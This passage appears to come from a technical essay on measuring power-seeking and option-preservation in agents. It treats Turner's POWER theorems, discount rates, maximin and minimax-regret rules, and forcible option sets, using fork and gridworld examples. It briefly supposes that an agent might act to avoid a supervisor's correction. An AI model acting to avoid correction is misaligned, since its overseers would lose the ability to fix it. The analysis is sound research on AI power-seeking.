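Few people would describe a real system as having a γ of exactly 1, so it matters whether these results also hold slightly below it. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, up to and including γ = 1. So if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does at every γ close enough to 1. This argument covers only POWER, not which action is optimal, and it doesn't establish how close to 1 γ must be.

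In his thesis, Turner uses Blackwell optimality to extend the theorem to optimal actions. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal at every γ above some threshold below 1. Turner proves that for almost all reward functions, the average-optimal long-run patterns are the same ones that Blackwell-optimal policies produce. This equivalence also holds for almost all complete orbits, so Theorem 6.13 holds for them when γ is sufficiently close to 1.

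"Almost all" has its mathematical meaning here. The exceptions take up no volume in the space of reward functions, but they include some very simple goals. Turner's example gives a reward of 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest. A longer version of the fork, with three corridor states between the start and A and the other side unchanged, shows how such a goal can be an exception. There are eight possible places for the reward.

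| | Waiting is better | Committing is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Any γ between 0 and 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Under average reward, only A, B and C matter, and waiting is favoured by two to one. At every γ below 1, however close to 1, rewards that the agent can collect only once also matter. Three of these are in the corridor to A and only one is at the hub, so the majority favours committing.

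For ordinary goals, the majority eventually settles as γ approaches 1, but no single γ is close enough to 1 for all of them. In the original fork with a hub that gives no reward, suppose B is worth 1 and A is worth slightly less than 1 but more than γ. An agent maximising average reward waits, while a discounting agent still commits to A. With uniform rewards, the two disagree on 2(1 − γ)/3 of all goals, which is about 0.7 per cent at γ = 0.99. With 69 steps without reward and a million outcomes, they disagree on about half of all goals at the same γ.

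Grand-Clément and Petrik prove a general bound on how close γ must be to 1 to guarantee that average reward is a safe guide. The bound depends on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the rewards and transition probabilities. For a fork with rewards in tenths between 0 and 1, it requires γ to be within about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴² of 1, although any γ above 0.9 is enough in this fork. The bound has to cover every environment of that size, including awkward ones, so it is far stricter than necessary for most of them.

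Checking a few values of γ isn't a reliable substitute. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, an agent can take a reward of 1 at once or follow a path worth 6γ − 8γ². Following the path is better when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, and taking the reward is better when γ is below 1/4 or above 1/2. They also prove that, for any number of chosen values of γ, there is an environment with only two policies where the better policy changes at each of those values. Turner shows that two policies can swap places at most 2n − 1 times in an environment with n states, so the number of changes is always finite in a finite environment.

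### When more POWER is a detour

Even at γ = 1, an action that leads to more POWER may be suboptimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an environment with rewards drawn from a uniform distribution, in which going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to 2/3, but going north is optimal for only one third of goals.

The following layout produces these numbers. An agent starts by going to either X or Y. At X it can stay permanently or move to Y, and at Y it can stay permanently or move to Z, where it remains. The agent can end up in any of three states from X, which has a POWER of 3/4 in the limit, but in only two from Y, which has a POWER of 2/3. An agent that likes X best goes to X, but one that likes Y or Z best goes straight to Y, because going through X would use up a step in a less rewarding state.

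X has more POWER because it is very valuable to the third of agents that want to stay there and almost as good as Y for the others. POWER is a mean, so it depends on how much each agent gains, whereas the share of goals for which an action is optimal does not. Theorem 6.13 doesn't rule this out, because going to X and going to Y can lead to some of the same final states. When two actions lead to entirely separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other, as in the original fork, the action with more options tends both to be average-optimal and to lead to more POWER.

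The average-reward criterion ignores the delay from a detour, so going to X is optimal for every goal as long as the agent can still reach Y and Z from there. Two thirds of agents should avoid the detour, but only a criterion that gives some weight to delay can show this.

### Maps of POWER at different discount rates

Gridworld experiments show how γ changes which positions look powerful. In these small simulated environments, an agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. The experimenters drew each cell's reward independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, computed the optimal policy for each set of rewards, and averaged the results to find every cell's POWER.

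In a maze with a γ of 0.01, junctions had the most POWER, corridors had less and dead ends had the least. Cells of the same type had about the same POWER wherever they were. With a γ of 0.99, the highest values clustered around a few cells near the centre. Two junctions that offered the same immediate moves could therefore have similar POWER at the low γ but different POWER at the high one. In one pair, one junction was at least 10 steps from the far corner, and the other was no more than 7 steps from any cell. A larger, less regular grid of 220 cells showed the same change between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

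In the experiments, the centre of a three-by-three grid also had more POWER than a corner. The limits for this grid are easy to calculate, and they explain the change in the maps.

| Cell | Cells within one step, including itself | POWER as γ approaches 0 | Average distance to the best cell | POWER at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.9 |
| Edge | 4 | 0.80 | 1.67 | 0.9 |
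| Centre | 5 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.9 |

A very impatient agent cares only about the best reward it can get on its next move, so its POWER depends on the number of neighbouring cells. An agent with a γ of 1 can eventually reach the best of the nine cells from anywhere and doesn't care how long the trip takes, so every cell has the same POWER. If γ is just below 1, the length of the trip still matters a little, so the centre has slightly more POWER than the other cells.

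A strong pattern on a patient agent's map can therefore represent very small differences in POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells can differ by no more than 0.01. The colours on the experimenters' animated map don't show how small these differences are, because they run from the lowest value to the highest separately for each γ. Greater patience removes differences in POWER that the agent can reverse, but not those it can't. In the fork, the agent can't undo its choice, so the gap between the hub and A is 1/6 at every γ.

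Changing γ can also reverse which of two positions has more POWER. Suppose one position offers a choice of three rooms that all lead to the same dead end, while another leads through a single corridor to a choice of two dead ends. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then as γ goes from near 0 to 1, the first position's POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2, while the second's rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

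At γ = 1, no action can be expected to increase an agent's POWER, because the agent can already reach anything it could reach after moving, and delay doesn't make it less valuable. Turner concludes that if an agent can stay put, doing so seeks at least as much POWER as any other action. A sceptic about measures of optionality asked whether they imply that babies have more power than adults, since every later decision rules something out. Expected POWER does behave this way at γ = 1. At lower values of γ, an agent can gain POWER by moving closer to things it might want, which is nearer to what people usually mean by gaining power.

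### Ways to do without discounting

A modeller who doesn't want to choose γ has several alternatives. The simplest is to count only final outcomes, as in Tarsney's finite trees, so that delay doesn't reduce an outcome's value. Another is to add up rewards over T periods. Delay then reduces the total, but rewards after period T don't count, so an agent in its last period has no reason to keep an option that would bring a reward only later.

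Average reward avoids a cut-off, but what happens in any finite stretch of time has no effect on it. Suppose the agent may stay at the unpaid hub as long as it likes, and B pays 1 per step. A policy that leaves for B with a probability of one in a million at each step has an average reward of 1, the same as leaving at once, while a policy that never leaves has an average reward of 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that average reward can jump like this after a tiny change in policy. An agent that maximises average reward therefore has a reason to use its options eventually, but not at any particular step.

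Blackwell optimality corrects this by comparing policies at values of γ just below 1. At least one Blackwell-optimal policy exists in any environment with finitely many states and actions. The difference between two policies' discounted values is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. Because there are also finitely many pairs of policies, there is some value of γ below 1 after which no pair changes order. Any policy that is optimal at a γ beyond that value stays optimal as γ approaches 1.

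Every Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-optimal, but an average-optimal policy may waste time in ways that a Blackwell-optimal policy can't. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) treats Blackwell optimality as the limit of a series of criteria, called m-discount optimality, that give increasing weight to such short-term differences.

Overtaking criteria compare running totals without using γ. On a common version, one plan is at least as good as another if, for any positive margin, its total eventually stays no more than that margin behind the other's. This criterion is intuitive but can't rank every pair of plans. Suppose one plan enters a loop with alternating rewards of 0 and 2, and another receives 1 before entering the same loop. The first plan's totals are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 and the second's are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5. The lead keeps changing at every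 step, so neither plan is at least as good as the other. Blackwell's criterion prefers the second plan because its discounted value is higher at every γ below 1.

The table applies each rule to the fork when the hub and C pay nothing.

| Rule | A pays 0.9, B pays 1 | A and B both pay 1 | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting with γ = 0.8 | commit | commit | most of the distant future |
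| Utility of the final outcome | wait | indifferent | delay and everything on the way |
| Total over T periods | wait if T is at least 11 | commit | everything after period T |
| Average reward | wait | indifferent | everything before the long run |
| Blackwell optimality | wait | commit | delay, if there is any lasting gain |
| Overtaking | wait | commit | delay, if there is any lasting gain |

A modeller must also choose how to add up results over time for an agent that plans for the worst case. Such an agent may know only a range for each transition probability and choose the policy whose worst result within those ranges is best. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) proves that in this setting an average-optimal policy comes within any chosen margin of the best worst-case reward per step, once γ is close enough to 1. A policy with such a small shortfall per step can still include a long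 delay.

The last three rules in the table remove γ from the model only by making the agent as patient as possible. If the agent got no reward at the hub for a million steps before it could go to B, waiting would still be optimal under all three, because after ten million steps the total reward from waiting would overtake the total from committing. A finite horizon allows for less patience, but the modeller then has to choose T, which in the fork has the same effect as choosing γ.

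## Replacing probabilities over goals with worst-case rules

POWER and the other averages need a weight for every possible goal. A modeller who can't defend any particular weights can instead list the possible goals and judge each action by how badly it could turn out for any of them. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) compares the two standard ways of doing this. Let u(x, g) be the value of action x to an agent with goal g.

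- Maximin, from the statistician Abraham Wald: find the lowest u(x, g) for each action, and choose the action whose lowest value is highest.
- Minimax regret, from Leonard Savage: the regret of x under g is the value of the best available action for g, minus u(x, g). Find the largest regret for each action, and choose the action whose largest regret is smallest.

Savage proposed the second rule because the first seemed too conservative. Neither formula contains a probability.

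### Choosing before or after the goal is known

How much these rules value open options depends on whether the agent learns its goal before it has to choose. Take an agent at the hub of the reversible fork, and suppose that exactly one of A, B and C is worth 1 to it and the others are worth 0. If it must pick an outcome without knowing which, the hub's worst-case value is

the maximum over outcomes x of the minimum over goals g of u(x, g) = 0,

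because each outcome is worthless under two of the three goals. Being stuck at A also has a worst-case value of 0, so B and C have added nothing. If the agent learns its goal first, the two operations change places:

the minimum over goals g of the maximum over outcomes x of u(x, g) = 1.

The hub's options now count in full. An agent that has to choose without knowing the goal can narrow the gap a little by randomising. If it picks each outcome with probability 1/3, its expected value is 1/3 whatever the goal.

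In robust optimisation, the mathematics of planning for worst cases, these are called here-and-now and wait-and-see decisions. Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu (2020), in *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*, describe two equivalent ways to model the wait-and-see kind. The decision maker can write down in advance what to do in each case, or decide when the case arises. So it doesn't matter when the agent forms its plan, as long as the plan can depend on what it learns. Vayanos and colleagues focus mainly on information that somebody has to pay for. An oil company, for example, learns exactly how much oil a field holds only after it has built an expensive platform there. The fork is similar if the agent can learn its goal only by going to the hub.

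Imperfect information can also raise the worst case. *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI*, a proposal for designers who are unsure what their machines should value, gives an example with two possible goals. Outcome 1 is worth 5 under the first goal and 0 under the second, outcome 2 is the reverse, and a compromise is worth 3 under both. Without information about which goal is right, a maximin agent takes the compromise. If it first gets a signal that identifies the right goal with probability 0.75, following the signal is worth 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under either goal, more than the compromise's 3. The agent therefore keeps outcomes 1 and 2 available and uses the signal to choose between them, without assigning a probability to either goal.

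This reasoning suits a machine still waiting for instructions, but not an agent like Omohundro's book lover, which cares only about its present goal.

### What an agent will pay to wait

Suppose the agent at the start of the reversible fork will learn its goal at the hub, but the delay reduces the value of the outcome it wants from 1 to 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1. This c corresponds to 1 − γ in a discounted model.

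| Action | Goal is A | Goal is B or C | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − c |
| Wait | 1 − c | 1 − c | 1 − c | c |

If the goal is A, the best action is to commit, so waiting has a regret of c. If the goal is B or C, the best action is to wait, which gets the agent 1 − c, so committing has a regret of 1 − c.

Let p be the probability that the goal is A. An agent that maximises expected value has an expected payoff of p from committing, so it waits when c is below 1 − p. A maximin agent waits whenever c is below 1. An agent that minimises its largest regret, without randomising, waits when c is below 1/2. The last two thresholds don't depend on p, so a worst-case rule can make an agent more or less willing to wait than maximising expected value would.

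| Rule | c = 0.2, p = 0.9 | c = 0.6, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | commit (0.9 against 0.8) | wait (0.4 against 0.3) |
| Maximin | wait (0.8 against 0) | wait (0.4 against 0) |
| Minimax regret | wait (regret 0.2 against 0.8) | commit (regret 0.4 against 0.6) |

In the first case the agent will almost certainly want A, but both worst-case rules make it give something up to keep the other two outcomes available. In the second, the regret minimiser gives up a certain 0.4 for a 30 per cent chance of 1. Kurtz and van Parys object to minimising regret on these grounds. They show that it can protect against the worst case even less well than ignoring the uncertainty, because it gives weight to gains in the best case.

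Randomising reduces the largest regret further. An agent that commits with probability q has an expected regret of (1 − q)c if the goal is A and q(1 − c) if the goal is B or C. Raising q lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = c. The largest expected regret is then c(1 − c), which is 0.16 instead of 0.2 in the first case and 0.24 instead of 0.4 in the second. A maximin agent gains nothing by randomising here, because any chance of committing makes it worse off if the goal is B or C.

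### Insurance and lotteries

In the reversible fork, a maximin agent would give up 99 per cent of an outcome's value to keep all three options open, but only because committing might leave it with nothing. Suppose instead that A is worth 0.5 whatever the goal, while B is worth 1 under one goal and 0 under another. Committing to A now guarantees 0.5. Waiting yields 1 − c if B turns out to be good and 0.5(1 − c) if it doesn't. Waiting has the lower worst case, so a maximin agent commits to A however small c is, even when waiting could nearly double its payoff and would risk losing almost nothing. A regret minimiser waits if c is below 1/3.

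Environmental economists met the same reversal when they tried to justify the safe minimum standard, a constraint on development that favours preservation. Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations of the safe minimum standard*, recounts how Richard Bishop defended the standard by applying the worst-case rule to an insurance problem, in which preservation avoids a possible loss. Bishop and Richard Ready later found that the rule favours development in a lottery version of the problem. The reversible fork resembles the insurance problem, and the example with a safe A resembles the lottery. Palmini prefers minimax regret, which favours preservation in both problems unless the benefits of development are too large.

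Even very good information can be worthless to a maximin agent. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems* (2023) proves that maximin rules for choosing between a new treatment and the status quo keep the status quo regardless of the data. For example, suppose the status quo is worth 0.5, the treatment is worth either 1 or 0, and a test identifies which with 99 per cent accuracy. Following the test is worth 0.995 if the treatment is good, but 0.495 if it is bad, because the test occasionally recommends a bad treatment. A maximin agent ignores the test because 0.495 is less than the 0.5 it gets by keeping the status quo. The largest regret from following the test is only 0.005, compared with 0.5 from always keeping the status quo.

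### Succeeding wherever success is possible

Minimax regret has a more general advantage when results divide clearly into successes and failures. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, prove that a regret-minimising policy succeeds in every case where success is possible, under two conditions:

- Some single policy succeeds in every case where any policy could.
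- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the range of values within either class.

The proof starts with the policy in the first condition, which always gets a result in the same class as the best possible one, so its regret is always smaller than the gap. A policy that fails where success was possible has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it can't minimize maximum regret.

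The unknown in their work is the environment, such as the layout of a maze, but the argument applies equally to an unknown goal. In the reversible fork, an agent that waits gets what it wants, whatever its goal is. A success is worth 1 or 1 − c and a failure is worth 0, so the second condition requires c to be less than 1 − c, which gives the same threshold of 1/2 as before.

Maximin has no such guarantee. In a counterexample from Dennis and colleagues, one policy scores 0 in both of two environments, and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. No policy can succeed in the second environment, yet a maximin agent chooses the first policy because its worst score is 0 rather than −1. Maximising expected value lacks the guarantee too. Suppose one policy scores 75, a success, in each of five environments, while five others each score 0 in a different environment and 100 in the other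 four. Whatever probabilities the environments have, at least one of these five has an expected score of 80 or more, so an agent that maximises expected value prefers it to the policy that always succeeds and accepts some risk of failure.

The difference also matters for training. When the program that designed practice mazes was set to minimise the agent's reward, it could do so by making the exit unreachable, and every policy does equally badly in such a maze. Dennis and colleagues replaced it with a program that maximised the gap in reward between the agent and a second agent in the same maze. An impossible maze scores zero on this objective, which therefore favoured mazes that were hard but solvable.

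*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to agents that learn the wrong goal. Its example is a mouse that should find cheese, in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. If the exceptions are rare enough, a mouse that always runs to the corner does nearly as well on average as one that looks for the cheese, but its regret is large in the exceptions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret is also within ε of optimal for any mix of mazes from the same set. In their grid-world experiments, regret-based training was more robust than training on random mazes, but it didn't always find such a policy.

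The theorem depends on the mouse seeing the maze before it moves, so that some policy has no regret in any maze. Waiting would likewise have no regret in the reversible fork if it carried no penalty. The theorem also assumes that the trainer can reliably reward the true goal, even in the exceptional mazes. It therefore deals with uncertainty about situations and doesn't help a designer who is unsure what the goal should be.

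### When every action rules out some goal

In the original fork the hub no longer leads to A, so no action serves all three goals.

| Action | Goal is A | Goal is B or C | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − c |
| Wait | 0 | 1 − c | 0 | 1 |

Maximin ranks the two actions equally. Minimax regret favours committing at any positive c, even though waiting serves two of the three goals. It does so only because A is worth slightly more than the outcomes at the hub, so missing A causes slightly more regret. Both right-hand columns would stay the same if the hub had a thousand outcomes, each the object of a different possible goal. An agent that gave the three goals equal probability would wait whenever c was below 1/2, and with a thousand outcomes at the hub it would wait for almost any value of c.

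Allowing agents to randomise doesn't restore the hub's advantage. A regret minimiser then commits with probability 1/(2 − c), and a maximin agent with probability (1 − c)/(2 − c). When c is 0.2, these are about 0.56 and 0.44. Both are close to one half, and neither depends on how many outcomes the hub offers.

Turner proves a general limit of this kind. He first defines proportional regret, which measures the shortfall as a share of what was at stake:

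(best value − value obtained) / (best value − worst value),

where best and worst refer to what any policy could get under the same reward function. The result is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for the worst one. His "no free lunch" theorem then says that the largest proportional regret of any policy is at least 1/2 if three conditions hold:

- The set of possible reward functions contains some R and also a reversed version of it, −mR + b, where m is positive.
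- The agent's choices make a difference under R.
- The policy can't depend on which reward function is the true one.

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number or adding a constant leaves proportional regret unchanged, so the reversed version of R can be treated as −R. The best policy for R is the worst for −R, and vice versa. A policy whose proportional regret is x under R therefore has 1 − x under −R, so its regret is at least 1/2 under one of them. If an agent can move between two states and the reward is in one or the other, it reaches this limit at γ = 1 by alternating between them forever.

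Even an ordinary set of goals can contain such a pair. Turner shows that a set will contain one if each state's reward can take any value in some interval and the agent has any meaningful choice. *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI* describes the same problem under maximin. If the designers give the status quo a value of 0 under every goal, and list both a goal and its opposite, then anything that helps one harms the other, so the machine's safest choice may be to shut down.

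Learning the goal later is a way around the theorem, and here Turner's result does favour keeping options open. Suppose a supervisor can switch the agent to the optimal policy for the true goal after t steps, and the agent can always get back to its starting state within k steps. Its proportional regret is then at most

1 − γ^(t + k),

whatever the goal. With t and k both equal to 5, this is about 0.10 at γ = 0.99 and 0.65 at γ = 0.9. It falls to zero as γ approaches 1, because the agent can undo its mistakes and the time it has lost no longer matters. Turner calls his assumption about the supervisor optimistic, since an agent might act to avoid correction.

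The bound no longer holds if the first step is irreversible. In the original fork, committing has a proportional regret of 1 if the goal is B or C, as does waiting if the goal is A. Turner gives a similar example and remarks that one of the moves is intuitively "less option-destroying", but the worst case is equally bad for both. He concludes that worst-case regret is too restrictive in such environments, even with a perfect supervisor. Elsewhere in his thesis, the agent maximises its expected performance over a range of plausible goals, which again requires probabilities over those goals.

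### Narrowing the set of goals

Turner's theorem applies when the possible goals include opposites. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start from a narrower set, in which a user has given an upper and a lower bound for the reward of each action in each state. They then reduce the regret by asking questions. As in Turner's work, a policy is represented by its discounted visits f, and its value under rewards r is the sum r · f. The definition has three stages:

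- Regret of f under r: the largest r · h over all policies h, minus r · f.
- Maximum regret of f: the largest such regret over all r in the set.
- Minimax regret: the smallest maximum regret over all policies f.

If the last number is δ, no policy could outperform the chosen one by more than δ, whichever reward function in the set is the true one. This guarantee does not require assigning probabilities to the reward functions.

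A planner can find a maximin policy by working backwards one step at a time, because it can handle the worst case at each step separately. That method fails for regret because it would let the imaginary opponent pick a different reward function at every step, when the user has only one. Regan and Boutilier instead keep a short list of the opponent's replies, each consisting of a reward function and the best policy for it. They find the policy with the smallest maximum regret against that list, then search all possible replies for the one that gives this policy the most regret. If it gives more regret than any reply on the list, they add it and repeat. Otherwise they have the answer. The search takes a lot of computation, and in their tests the exact version was practical only for small problems. An approximate version had an average error well below 10 per cent.

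The resulting policy is fixed before anyone knows the rewards, so its evaluation leaves out the value of options that the agent could use after learning more. In the reversible fork with c = 0.2, an agent that will never learn its goal minimizes its largest regret by going to A with probability 3/7 and to B and C with probability 2/7 each. That regret is 4/7, or about 0.57. If the agent learns the goal at the hub, it can reduce this to 0.2 by waiting.

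Regan and Boutilier obtain the missing information with yes-or-no questions about whether a particular reward is at least some amount. They ask about rewards that are both uncertain and important to either the current policy or the opponent's reply. In 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, fewer than 100 questions on average reduced the maximum regret to zero, even though about two thirds of the original uncertainty about rewards remained. In a larger problem of assigning computing resources to two servers, their questions covered only 12 per cent of the 900 rewards, while questions guided by maximin covered 68 per cent and led to worse policies. An agent waiting to learn its goal may therefore need to learn only a small part of it.

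### Assumptions that remain

Worst-case rules require a list of goals, a way to compare values across goals, and, for regret, a list of alternatives. They are not free of assumptions, though they are sometimes presented that way because they contain no probabilities.

The modeller makes an all-or-nothing judgement about probability when choosing which goals to list. Any listed goal counts as much as the others, even if it has only one chance in a billion, while an omitted goal doesn't count at all. In the original fork, removing A from the list makes both rules favour waiting. Adding a goal that nothing in the fork can satisfy doesn't affect regret, because every action is equally good for that goal. But it lowers every action's worst value to 0, so maximin can no longer rank the actions and violates Heitzig and Potham's condition on unreachable goals.

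Kurtz and van Parys use the example of a company choosing where to build a depot to show why the list matters. If the company trusts its forecast, it builds at the average location of its predicted customers. As it allows for larger forecasting errors, the best worst-case site moves towards the centre of the whole region, until the forecast no longer affects the choice. In a large region, the guarantee also becomes too weak to be useful. They point out that modern machine-learning predictions seldom come with error bounds that the company could use to decide how much error to allow for.

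The second requirement is that utilities for different goals be on a common scale. Adding 10 to all the utilities of an agent that wants B or C would not change what that agent does. But in the reversible fork, it makes A the worst-case goal for both actions. Under A, committing yields 1 and waiting yields 1 − c, so a maximin agent commits whenever c > 0. Maximin uses only the payoffs under the worst goal, and A is the worst goal here only because of where the modeller put the zero of each utility scale. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that the standard axioms for maximin single it out only if the ranges of achievable payoffs in different cases overlap. If payoffs in some cases are always lower than in all the others, a rule that ignores those bad cases can satisfy the same axioms.

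Regret does not depend on the zero point, because adding a constant raises the best value and the obtained value equally. It does depend on the unit. If we multiply the utilities for goal A by 10, waiting has a regret of 10c under that goal, and the agent waits only when c is below 1/11. Turner's proportional regret depends on neither the zero point nor the unit, because it divides regret by each goal's range, which treats every goal as having the same amount at stake. This division also changes the answer in the reversible fork. Committing has a proportional regret of 1 under goals B and C, since the agent loses everything it could have had, and waiting has one of c. The agent therefore waits whenever c is below 1, not just when c is below 1/2.

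The third requirement is the list of alternatives. In the reversible fork with c = 0.6, a regret minimiser commits. A modified version adds a side road to a smaller hub that offers only B and C, where the delay penalty is 0.3 instead of 0.6.

| Action | Regret if the goal is A | Regret if the goal is B or C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wait at the original hub | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
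| Take the side road | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent doesn't take the side road, but it now waits instead of committing, because the side road has raised the standard for goals B and C. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats this kind of dependence on an unchosen option as a sign of ambiguity, which is uncertainty that no single probability distribution describes. An agent with such a distribution would rank committing and waiting the same way with or without the side road. The dependence is awkward for a definition of option-preservation, because opening a road elsewhere can change a position's rank.

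Worst-case rules can still be described using probabilities. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, treat each rule as a game against an opponent who chooses how likely each possibility is. When the game has an equilibrium, the worst-case choice is also a best choice for somebody who believes the opponent's probabilities. In the reversible fork, if a regret minimiser can randomise, its opponent sets the probability of A to 1 − c, where c is the cost of waiting. This makes committing and waiting equally good. The probability of A is therefore 0.8 when c is 0.2 and 0.4 when c is 0.6, even though the cost of waiting is no evidence about the goal. Lim and Park suggest using these probabilities as a check, by asking whether it would be reasonable to act as if they were true, but don't say that anyone believes them.

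### Options that the agent fails to use

A list of alternatives can also shrink as the agent acts, and the agent may then give something up to keep an option open but fail to use it. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) gives the example of a student whose exam in two days may be easy or hard. The numbers below satisfy the paper's conditions.

| Plan | Value if easy | Value if hard | Largest regret |
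|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Play both days | 7 | 2 | 7 |

The student minimises regret by playing today and planning to study tomorrow. By tomorrow, she can no longer study on both days. If she drops the option of studying on both days from the comparison, the best result with a hard exam falls from 9 to 4. Studying then has a largest regret of 3 and playing has one of 2, so she plays again. If she keeps that option in the comparison, the largest regrets are still 5 for studying and 7 for playing, so she studies as planned. She has learned nothing overnight, so her choice changes only because she compares fewer plans.

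Halpern and Leung prove that such reversals never happen if the agent learns nothing new and always compares its plans with every plan available at the start. If it learns something, reversals can occur even with this comparison, unless its beliefs meet a further condition. This is a serious restriction because learning is usually the reason for keeping options open. The fork avoids this restriction only because the agent learns its goal completely at the hub and has no uncertainty left when it chooses. An agent can also guard against reversals by predicting its own later choices and planning around them. It must then decide whether to measure regret against every plan or only those it would actually carry out, and *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) finds that either choice can be justified.

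## Securing options when the results of actions are uncertain

An agent at the hub of the reversible fork can be sure of reaching A, B or C, because every road reliably leads to its destination. If roads might be closed or actions might misfire, there may be outcomes that the agent could reach but can't guarantee. A modeller who can't put probabilities on these failures can still ask which outcomes the agent can bring about whatever happens.

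### Outcomes that an agent can force

The guaranteed option set of a position is the set of outcomes that the agent can force within T steps, whatever the environment does. To find the states from which an agent can force a particular outcome g, work backwards from it:

1. Start with a set W that contains only g.
2. Add every state in which the agent has an action all of whose possible results are already in W.
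3. Repeat step 2 until you have done it T times.

W then contains exactly the states from which the agent can force g within T steps. Running the procedure once for each outcome gives every state's guaranteed option set. The procedure requires a list of each action's possible results, but not probabilities, a discount rate or an infinite horizon.

Suppose an agent has two actions, a and b, and might want any of three outcomes, g1, g2 and g3. Action a leads either to a place X, which offers g1 and g2, or to a place Y, which offers g2 and g3, and the agent cannot control which. Action b always leads to a place Z, which offers g1 and g2. For g1, the first round adds X and Z, and the second adds the starting state, because b is certain to lead to Z. For g3, the first round adds Y, but the second adds nothing, because a might lead to X instead.

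| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Possible options | g1, g2, g3 | g1, g2 |
| Guaranteed options | g2 | g1, g2 |
| Average chance of success over the three goals, at even odds | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Counting possible options favours a, while counting guaranteed options favours b. The average chance of success across goals is the same for both, whatever the odds, because anything that makes g1 more likely after a makes g3 less likely. An agent that maximises its chance of success chooses b when it wants g1 and a when it wants g3, so neither count predicts its choice. The count of guaranteed options better describes an agent that plans for the worst case. That agent prefers b if it wants g1 and is indifferent if it wants g3, since it might miss g3 either way.

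Looking at outcomes one at a time still misses cases where the agent can guarantee one of several outcomes but can't choose which. After a, the agent can't force either g1 or g3, but it can ensure that it gets one of them by taking g1 at X and g3 at Y. For an agent that likes them equally, a carries no risk. The procedure can detect this if W starts with both outcomes instead of one.

A worst-case agent values a position at the highest v for which it can force the set of all outcomes worth at least v. So if one position lets an agent force every set of outcomes that another does, a worst-case agent is at least as well off in the first, whatever its goal. Comparing positions by the sets an agent can force is a counterpart of Tarsney's inclusion relation that uses no probabilities, even for chance events. This comparison ranks b above a, because after b the agent can force every non-empty set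 of outcomes except {g3}, while after a it can't force {g1} either.

Computer scientists use the same procedure to solve reachability games. In the version that *Featured Games* (2020) describes, two players take turns moving a token along the edges of a graph, and the first player wins if the token ever reaches a target. The states from which the first player can force this are the target's attractor, and a program can find them in time polynomial in the size of the graph. *Controller Synthesis for Timeline-based Games* (2022) defines an i-th attractor, the set of states from which a player can win in at most i steps. Stopping the procedure after T rounds produces the T-th attractor.

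T matters in the same way as any other horizon. At the start of the original fork, the agent can force A in one step but needs two steps to force B or C. Waiting therefore secures none of the three when T = 1. When T = 2, waiting secures two and committing secures one.

A guarantee is also a very strict standard. With the earlier noisy roads, which work 90 per cent of the time, the hub had about half a bit of empowerment, but the agent there can force neither B nor C. Suppose that a failed attempt returns the agent to the hub, so it can try again. B stays outside the guaranteed option set however large T is, because the procedure includes the case where every attempt fails, even though the chance of ten failures in a row is one in ten billion. The modeller therefore has to decide which results are possible at all, and worst-case rules over goals require the same all-or-nothing judgement.

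### Keeping a condition satisfied

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory to study the related problem of how a system can stay within given limits. The viability kernel of a constraint is the set of states from which the agent can keep the constraint satisfied. When the results of actions are uncertain, the natural definition includes only the states from which the agent can keep it satisfied whatever happens.

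The calculation for this version removes states instead of adding them. It starts with every state that satisfies the constraint, deletes each state in which every action might lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. Suppose Omohundro's chess robot must never run out of power before it reaches a charger. If it has one step's worth of charge and the charger is two steps away, its state satisfies the constraint now but isn't in the viability kernel.

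The constraint can also be about options. Suppose an agent may stay at the hub of the original fork for as long as it likes, and the constraint is that it must still be able to force at least two of the three outcomes. The start and the hub are in the viability kernel, while A, B and C are not. But the agent can satisfy this constraint forever only by staying at the hub and never taking any of the outcomes. Viability therefore suits a condition such as having power, which an agent needs for as long as it acts. A requirement to keep options open should have an end date, because otherwise keeping them open serves no further goal.

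### Robust Markov decision processes

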